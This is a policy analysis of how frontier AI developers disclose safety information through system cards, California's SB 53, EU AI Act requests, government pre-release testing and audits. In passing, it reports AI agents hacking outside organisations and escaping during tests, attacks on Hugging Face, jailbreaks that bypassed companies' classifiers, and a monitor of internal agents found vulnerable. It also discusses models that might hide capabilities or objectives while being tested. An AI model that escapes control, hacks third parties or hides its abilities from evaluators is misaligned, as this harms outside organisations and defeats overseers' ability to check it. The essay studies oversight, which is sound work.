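OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card. It never claimed that the model was experimental, but a spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (extract reproduced by AllSides, 2025). Nolan later summarised OpenAI's argument as being that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

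If a company has tested its strongest model and found it acceptably safe, a weaker model probably adds little danger, and staff may have better things to do than write another long report. But this reasoning depends on the second model being weaker at the tasks that matter for safety and having safeguards at least as good. A model that knows less but is worse at refusing harmful requests could be more useful to a criminal. GPT-4.1 also wasn't behind on everything. OpenAI reported on the launch page that paid graders preferred its websites to those built by GPT-4o, an earlier model, 80 percent of the time. A one-page report could have explained which tests OpenAI had run and why it thought the results for stronger models covered this one. Readers couldn't consult the card for o3 and o4-mini on launch day either, because it came out two days after GPT-4.1.

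OpenAI's reason fits the promises it had made at the time, since neither its White House nor its Seoul commitments required a report on a model weaker than the industry's best.

SB 53 covers models based on the computing power used to train them, regardless of whether better models exist, so OpenAI's stated reason for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1 would be irrelevant in California. OpenAI would have to show that the model fell below the act's computing threshold.

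A computing threshold is clearer than a company's opinion of its own model, but outsiders can't easily check whether a model meets it if the company keeps its computing figure private. The act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and developer. When making these recommendations, it must consider whether people outside the company can verify who is covered.

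### New versions of existing models

A developer must also publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of an existing frontier model. SB 53 doesn't define the phrase, but it requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Because each large developer sets its own threshold, two companies could make the same change and reach different conclusions without either breaking the law.

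Some changes are easy to classify. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* recorded an update to the instructions that shape the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, and few people would expect a new safety report for that. Deep Research is a harder case. OpenAI built it from an early version of o3, optimized it for web browsing and gave it the ability to run code. A developer could call the result a new model, a modified version of o3 or a product that uses o3. The choice matters because tools can make a model much more capable while leaving most of its training unchanged. OpenAI published a separate card for Deep Research, about seven weeks before the card for o3.

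Developers can also change the model behind a name. According to systems-analysis.ru, xAI retired the original Grok 4 identifier on 15 May 2026 and redirected requests for it to Grok 4.3. A business whose software still requested Grok 4 would then have received answers from Grok 4.3, and the Grok 4 model card would no longer have described the model it was using.

A report tied to a release will miss models and uses that stay inside the company, however the developer defines a release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that a system card may cover how internal models helped to build the released model but leave out their use in continuing research. It compares this with a separate report at regular intervals, such as every three months. That would give a fuller picture and wouldn't depend on a release, but the company would have to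 set up a new reporting process. The summaries of internal risk assessments that California requires are close to this kind of report, but the public can't read them.

### What a reader needs to judge a test

Suppose a developer reports in a card that its model scored 59 percent on a virology test and concludes that the risk is acceptable. A reader can't evaluate that conclusion without knowing how hard the questions were, how experts score on them, and whether the testers tried to get the model's best performance.

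McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned these needs into a checklist after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, on chemistry and biology that could help someone make a weapon. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- the threat that the test is meant to detect, with an example question
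- how the testers built and graded the test
- *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools and other techniques that testers use to draw out a model's abilities
- the results and their uncertainty
- a comparison, such as the scores of human experts
- the conclusion, including which results would have shown it to be wrong

The standard applies only to reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the report describes it completely. Such a report is still useful because readers can see that the test is bad. McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold details from the public that could help an attacker, if the developers show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

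Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them scored most evaluations separately, all three settled disagreements together, and they sent their judgments to the companies for comment. The OpenAI card for o3 shows how uneven a detailed report can be:

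| What a reader would want to know | Is it in the o3 card? |
|---|---|
| The answer format of the virology test | Yes, one correct choice per question |
| How human experts scored on the virology test | Yes |
| Whether OpenAI altered a published test of laboratory protocols | Yes, it explains the switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions |
| What the choice of answer format means for the virology result | No |
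| The margin of error on the virology result | No |
| An example question from a benchmark | No |
| How the testers elicited the model's abilities | Not in enough detail |
| Which results would have disproved OpenAI's conclusion | No |

The card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for the test of laboratory protocols. It met only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk.

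The missing explanation of the answer format could mislead readers. In OpenAI's version of the virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent, so a reader would conclude that the newer model was no better at virology. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. In SecureBio's run of that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The easier format may have hidden the improvement because both models had reached its practical ceiling. OpenAI couldn't have cited SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after OpenAI's card, but it could have warned readers that the format might hide differences between models.

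The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave margins of error for the virology test, but it left out human scores and compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts from other studies. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, which is more worrying than a small improvement over the previous Gemini. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so that comparison overstates how well the model did against them.

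Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons. It gave no example question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a complicated procedure. Publishing one question, with dangerous details removed, would have shown which while keeping the rest of the test secret.

Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and the other seven were met by none. Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying one another, as they could with their safety frameworks. These results probably overstate the quality of the industry's reports, because Reed and colleagues deliberately chose three of the most detailed ones. The reports also predate the checklist, so they can't show whether companies would follow it. All three researchers had helped to write the checklist.

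The gaps appear to extend well beyond biology. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported on a model, the outside group had provided 16.6 percent of these settings and the developer none. Most of the benchmarks measure general ability, and the databases used may miss details in long system cards, so these figures describe evaluation reporting in general better than they describe the safety sections of system cards.

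Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 percent in about half of the cases. The differences may come from legitimate choices about how to run the test, but readers can't check this unless organisations publish their settings.

An outside evaluator could make up for a safety report that lacks detail, if readers know what the evaluator did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods, although some evaluators publish their own accounts.

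Companies also differ on what a card is for. xAI says the main purpose of its Grok 4.5 card is to describe the model's capabilities so that readers know where it is most useful. Such a card can still include safety information, but readers looking for evidence of danger need different information from customers choosing a product. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reuses an internal set of requests from the Grok 4 card to test whether the model refuses harmful ones. This makes the two models easier to compare, but each test consists of a single request, so it can't show whether a user could get the model to comply by persisting over a long conversation.

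SB 53 requires large developers only to summarise their risk assessments, so none of these companies would have to complete the STREAM checklist. The act encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but expressly does not require them. A developer could therefore state on release day that it had tested for biological risks and the results fell below its threshold, without giving an example question, a human score or a margin of error.

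## Informing governments before release

A system card leaves out details that could help an attacker or a competitor, so a government that wants those details has to get them privately. Before a release, developers may tell officials that a model is coming, send them documents about it or let them test it. Most of this is confidential, so outsiders mainly learn what the agency or the company decides to announce.

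| Arrangement | What the developer provides | When | What the government can do | What the public knows about compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | Training plans, security measures, test results | During development | Ask for more information | That the government demanded reports |
| UK AI Security Institute | Access to unreleased models | Before release, by agreement | Test the model, advise the developer | Results for some models |
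| US testing agreements (since August 2024) | Access to models, often with weaker safeguards | Before and after release | Test the model, advise the developer | A count of evaluations |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Access to models with advanced hacking abilities | Up to 30 days before release | Test the model | Very little |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Notice, framework, model report | Notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold; report normally by release | Demand information and access, require safeguards, fine, request a recall | That providers have supplied information |
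| California, and New York from 2027 | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months or on another schedule | Read them; sue a developer that sends none | Very little, since the summaries are confidential |

### Reports on large training runs

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covered companies developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. These companies had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, who held those weights and what red-teaming had found. Because the duty began with planned training, officials could learn about a model months before it was ready to release.

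The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require information from industry for national defence. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the law to compel reports. That September the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly and estimated that at most 15 companies would meet the thresholds. The department hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

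The January announcement establishes that the government demanded reports. It doesn't establish how many companies owed one, sent one or left something out.

### Access for government testers

A report contains only what the developer chose to test and write down, but a government with access to the model can run its own tests.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before release. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute to do this. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the institute access to models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close. The companies had agreed to testing in principle but had not settled how early testers would get a model, how long they would have it, or which safeguards would be switched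 on, so a company could hand over a model two days before launch and say it had cooperated.

Access improved later in 2024. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October, and o1 before OpenAI released it in December. They published their findings. But in 2025 the British institute received Gemini 2.5 only after Google had released it. These cases don't establish how often developers give institutes their models before release, because an institute's published results don't list the models it never received.

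Developers also benefit from the arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* reports that government testers found several ways to bypass the classifiers, including jailbreaks that worked on almost any request, and that the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

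A missing test isn't always the developer's fault. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the British institute, according to a Telegraph report relayed in bdnews24's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). It had reversed that request by October 2026. If the report is right, someone counting missed British tests then would have blamed the companies for following their own government's request.

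The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. This helps testers, who learn little about how well a model could have answered a question about weapons if it refuses. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

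NIST reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. That is good evidence that the agreements are in use, but the announcement doesn't give the number of models tested, which could be only a few if each was tested several times. It also doesn't give the number of models that the companies released without a government test.

Even less is publicly known about a second American channel. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The same agencies set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). Developers of such models may give the government up to 30 days' access before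 release (Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The order states that it creates no power to license models or clear them in advance (Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

The administration finalized the voluntary framework in August but still hadn't published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers, let alone whether their developers took part.

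### Notices and model reports in Europe

European regulators have stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, require providers to reduce risks, fine them, and request that they restrict or recall a model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The two weeks for giving notice can start as soon as a provider learns that a model will cross the threshold, so the notice can arrive during training. The model report that the code's signatories send must cover how the provider has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop or evaluate other models, so officials also learn something about internal use.

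If something looks inadequate, the AI Office starts with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and uses its legal powers only if these aren't enough. This probably fixes problems faster than a lawsuit would. But because the talks are private, outsiders can't tell whether a provider submitted a good report at the start or corrected a poor one during the talks.

Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Outsiders could compare this list with independent estimates of the computing power used to train each model, and ask about any models that seem to be missing.

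The lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal information requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported on them on 26 August.

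The Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, but that number overstates the amount of safety enforcement. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The set sent to more than 30 companies asked about copyright and summaries of training data, and went to providers that had published no such summary and had not joined the informal talks. The other set, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release, went to recipients the Commission didn't name. Receiving a request isn't evidence of a breach. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said some providers got no request because officials had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

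It's also unclear whether these requests were binding. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, notes that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Mondaq says information requests are generally legally binding, but that for certain AI systems a company needn't answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, Article 101 of the Act allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. That favours treating the AI Office's requests as binding, but a provider could cite their title to argue otherwise.

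In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. It had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article. The public rarely learns what a regulator thought of companies' submissions, but this case concerns voluntary disclosures about incidents, not the model reports that the companies must submit before release.

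Anthropic and OpenAI both replied to the Commission's requests. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

Any such case may depend on whether the Act applies before release. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules don't cover research, testing or development. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but said they would apply if a model escaped and affected the European market. On that reading, the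 Commission could act on an escape but would have a weaker legal basis for acting against a company that had only tested a dangerous model carelessly.

The AI Office also needs staff who can understand the information it receives. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* later put the total staff at around 125. It also reported that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders. A legal right to demand access may be of little use if the provider's home government objects.

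### Summaries of risk from internal use

A company can use a model to write code, generate training data or run experiments long before releasing it, and sometimes never releases it. California's law doesn't specify what a large developer's summary to the Office of Emergency Services must include about this use, so the developer could send two paragraphs or twenty pages.

Jacob Charnock and three co-authors tried to fill that gap. Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do "privileged" work, meaning tasks that shape the company's own research or infrastructure. This includes a model that is already on sale, if staff also use it to train its successor. They propose questions about the models' capabilities, use, safeguards and governance, and would put four first:

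- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most useful because its answer is a number that can change. If experts reviewed 90 percent of such changes at a company in January and 30 percent in June, the company has given its models much more freedom, even if its written policy is the same.

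Companies have some good reasons not to publish the answers. A description of how a company monitors its models could help an intruder, or a misaligned model, avoid detection. A jump in the share of computing power that goes to internal models could reveal that a company is automating its research, and rivals might speed up in response. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish a short summary and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

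Even when reports are confidential, companies still face the most awkward risk, that the regulator will find their practices inadequate. A company that expects this may avoid looking closely for problems it would have to disclose. California strengthens this incentive by requesting summaries of assessments the developer has made. A developer couldn't openly stop assessing risk from internal use, because its framework must describe how it does so, but it could assess that risk less thoroughly.

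Reports can also come too late. If a developer submits a summary on 1 April and gives a powerful new model access to its training code on 2 April, the emergency office might not hear about it until July. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They concede that companies would have to notice and declare such changes themselves, and that frequent reports might be rushed.

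They also concede that regulators would find it hard to verify the reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later prove them wrong. That argument is weaker for a confidential summary, which only a few officials can check, than for a public framework, which journalists and former employees can compare with what they know.

### Counting confidential reports

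The basic measure of compliance would be simple:

*compliance rate = complete reports received on time / reports due*

Outsiders cannot see the figures needed to calculate how often AI developers report to governments before release. A developer can announce that it sent its own report, but only the agency that receives all developers' reports can publish the overall rate.

Suppose California has six large developers and all follow the default three-month schedule. Between January and September 2026 they would owe 18 summaries. If the emergency office received 15 on time, the rate would be 83 percent. Now suppose a seventh developer had crossed the computing threshold without telling anyone. The true number due would be 21, and the true rate 71 percent. An agency that doesn't know every company that owes a report is therefore likely to overstate the compliance rate. New York's registration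 scheme should help from 2027, although a company that hides its training runs could also fail to register.

So far, officials have released much less information than a rate would provide. CAISI gave its count of evaluations, and the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that the AI Act had made providers hand over information but declined to give details. An agency could publish the two numbers in the formula without revealing anything about a model. But with only six companies, a single missing report would lead people to guess which company hadn't sent it. That may make officials reluctant to publish, but it would also give companies a strong reason to report on time.

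### Evaluators inside the company

A timely report can still be wrong, and an agency with few staff can't easily find out. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. The White House accord that both companies signed later that month also includes a promise of third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

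Earlier work by METR shows some of what outside evaluators can do with inside access. One of its researchers, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR later assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR could not have found the vulnerabilities or compared the four companies' unreleased models from system cards.

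An embedded evaluator is more useful to a government if the contract allows the evaluator to report to officials directly. California's emergency office could then check a quarterly summary with someone who had watched staff use the models. If the evaluator may report only to the company, officials still have to rely on the company's account.

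## Checking conduct against the published framework

SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so each company writes the rules that a court may later apply to it. National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026) notes that the act gives private parties no right to sue over non-compliance, so a watchdog that thinks it has found a breach can only publish its argument and hope the Attorney General acts on it.

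### How a check would run

Suppose a company promises in its framework that two outside teams will attack the safeguards of any model that scores above 50 percent on its hacking test. To check one release against that promise, someone would have to find the clause in the version in force on the release date, confirm that the model scored above 50 percent, identify the teams that attacked the safeguards, and decide whether their work satisfied the clause. Any of these steps can go wrong. The company might have rewritten the clause a week before the release, measured 48 percent because its testers used weak prompts, or counted a subsidiary as one of the two outside teams.

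Outsiders can usually find the clause if the company keeps old versions online and makes clear which document is its legal framework. They depend on the system card for the score. They can rarely learn what staff did unless the company describes it or an employee comes forward. Only a court can settle a dispute over whether the conduct satisfied the clause. The final version of SB 53 dropped the rulemaking authority that an earlier version had given the Attorney General, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so the office can't clarify a disputed phrase by issuing rules.

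### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a rating for models that could help someone do serious harm by hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule this out.

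Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan writes that the Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. These safeguards address the risk of a *misaligned* model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, and are separate from those that stop criminals from misusing a model. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put the misalignment safeguards in place before the release.

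OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the clause, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to a statement in the system card that developers need the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that ability, OpenAI said, so the model didn't need them. The two sides were therefore applying different rules:

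*Midas Project: High in cybersecurity → misalignment safeguards*

*OpenAI: High in cybersecurity and long-range autonomy → misalignment safeguards*

The framework's wording, as Nolan describes it, supports the Midas Project's reading. It ties the safeguards to the cybersecurity risk, while the autonomy condition comes from the system card that OpenAI published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's version does have a sensible purpose. Safeguards against sabotage matter less for a model that can't work alone for long, because it has fewer opportunities to sabotage anything.

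A company is entitled to explain what its framework meant, but a clarification that adds a condition is hard to distinguish from an amendment. Under SB 53's procedure for amendments, OpenAI could have revised the framework before the release and published a justification. The Midas Project similarly argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them first.

The choice of reading would probably decide a lawsuit, because it determines what the state would have to prove. On the Midas Project's reading, most of the facts are already public. OpenAI has said that it treated the model as High, and it reportedly argues that it didn't need the safeguards, rather than that it applied them. On OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to show that the model was capable of long-range autonomy, which OpenAI concedes it has no definitive way to measure. It relied on substitute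 tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion but doesn't refute it, since even the top-scoring model could fall short of the threshold.

OpenAI also handled its two uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model was High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but it assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it couldn't definitively measure that. OpenAI did have test results to support the second assumption. Still, if it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have been required under either reading.

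A court might hesitate to hold OpenAI's caution against it. If treating a model as High "to be safe" triggers every duty that comes with the rating, a careful company takes on legal risks that a careless one avoids by waiting for proof. OpenAI could have argued that a precautionary rating doesn't trigger the clause, although Nolan doesn't report that it did. But that argument would let a company claim credit for precaution without accepting the obligations.

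The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September, after OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises in the framework to assess each new model in four categories, including manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. The tier determines which safeguards the company will apply. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, first in preview and later in full, and GPT-6 Astra, but none of the three system cards mentions a tier.

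Anyone can check this by searching three public documents for the tiers. Deciding whether OpenAI broke the law is harder, because a promise to *assign* a tier isn't necessarily a promise to *publish* it, and OpenAI might have recorded the tiers internally. But SB 53 separately requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the results, in their transparency reports. If OpenAI assessed loss of control under its framework, it arguably had to publish a summary, and if it made no such assessment, it broke the promise in the framework.

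OpenAI told Fortune, as it had in February, that it was "confident" in its compliance, and again called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. This suggests the defence that ratings under that older framework can stand in for tiers under the newer one. The defence is fairly persuasive for hacking, because OpenAI published a "critical" rating for Astra, the highest on its scale, which gives readers at least as much information as a tier would. It is weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk as a whole, only narrower ones such as AI that improves itself. The accusation is itself weak on manipulation, because the newer framework sets no danger levels for it.

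| Part of the check | GPT-5.3-Codex, February | Risk tiers, September |
|---|---|---|
| The clause | Misalignment safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk; OpenAI adds an autonomy condition | A tier in each risk category for every new model |
| The facts that trigger it | OpenAI treated the model as High; its autonomy is uncertain | OpenAI released new models |
| What OpenAI did | It argues that it didn't need the disputed safeguards | It published no tiers; any internal assessments are private |
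| Whether that satisfies the clause | Depends on which reading is right | Depends on whether OpenAI had to publish tiers and whether older ratings can replace them |

Neither accusation has produced a ruling on what SB 53 requires. The Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, but the two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In this suit, the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

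The suit could still help establish what staff did. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, expects that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, adds that the public would get this account only if the case doesn't settle before trial. Discovery is also slow and starts after something has gone wrong.

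### What outside verification would add

An auditor could look at the same records without a lawsuit. SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a section on third-party audits. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, left that section out of SB 53. He has predicted that such provisions could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

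SB 53 depends on someone checking companies' conduct against their published frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma for lawmakers: acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the expertise, and government bodies then verify what the companies claim.

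California's system relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. The state receives summaries and incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't provide for anyone to compare them with what happened inside the company. Ziosi and her co-authors conclude that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate and assess. They also list how detailed a framework should be as one of the choices the state makes in implementing the law. That choice affects verification because an auditor can't check a company's conduct against a clause that doesn't specify what the company will do.

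*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out how audits could work. An auditor would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The paper grades audits by AI Assurance Level, or AAL, according to how much confidence they justify:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
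| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor working at the lowest level could have examined OpenAI's substitute tests for autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex and judged whether they supported the company's conclusion. An auditor at AAL-2 would probably also have read the Safety Advisory Group's records, interviewed staff and found out which safeguards were running on the release date. Neither could have decided what the clause meant, but either might have noticed its two readings before the release, when OpenAI could still have rewritten it.

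Audits also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and the software around them. It proposes that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions are no longer met, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. An annual audit, such as Illinois will require from 2028, could miss many of these changes. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within about seven months.

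### What tests cannot establish

Even an auditor with full access would struggle to verify some claims. The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour can show that it has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks a hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as one that never had it.

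The argument is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with such an objective would always behave well under test, a clean result leaves the chance at 10 percent. If the test would catch half of such models and never accuses an innocent one, a clean result lowers the chance to

*(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 5.3 percent*

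A test that finds no problem is useful evidence only if there is reason to believe it would have caught one. Nobody can be sure of that when a model might recognise that it is being tested.

OpenAI decided that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need certain safeguards because the model hadn't shown long-range autonomy in tests. One purpose of those safeguards is to stop a model from hiding its true capabilities, so a model that hid its autonomy during testing would also have avoided the safeguards against doing so. None of the reporting suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex did this, but behavioural tests alone couldn't rule it out.

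Seth and Sankarapu want outside evaluators to examine models' internal workings too, using methods such as the linear probe, a simple statistical tool for finding patterns in a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. At those rates, if only one answer in a thousand were deceptive, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. Independent evaluators also rarely have the access to a model's internals that probes require, and Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that such methods aren't mature enough to fill the gap by themselves.

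The paper rates laws by comparing the access needed to check the claims they rely on with the access evaluators normally get. It rates the EU's duties for the most powerful models amber, meaning evaluators could close the gap with better access arrangements. It rates SB 53 red, meaning evaluators couldn't close the gap with the tools now in wide use. The rating for SB 53 seems too harsh. The paper treats the law as relying on proof that a model has no catastrophic capabilities, but SB 53 mainly requires developers to describe and follow their own procedures. The paper also lists civil penalties among the provisions dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53, although SB 53 has them.

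The argument does not apply to a large part of an auditor's work. Auditors can usually use logs, minutes and interviews to check whether staff ran a promised test, switched on a safeguard or obtained a committee's approval. A developer's breach of its own framework will often be a failure to take steps like these. The limits of testing matter most when a clause depends on a property of the model itself, as OpenAI's autonomy condition does.

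### Who would do the checking

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Developers that grant outsiders access today usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that these developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer. It also calls for other ways of paying auditors, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI models, so some of them have an interest in demand for audits.

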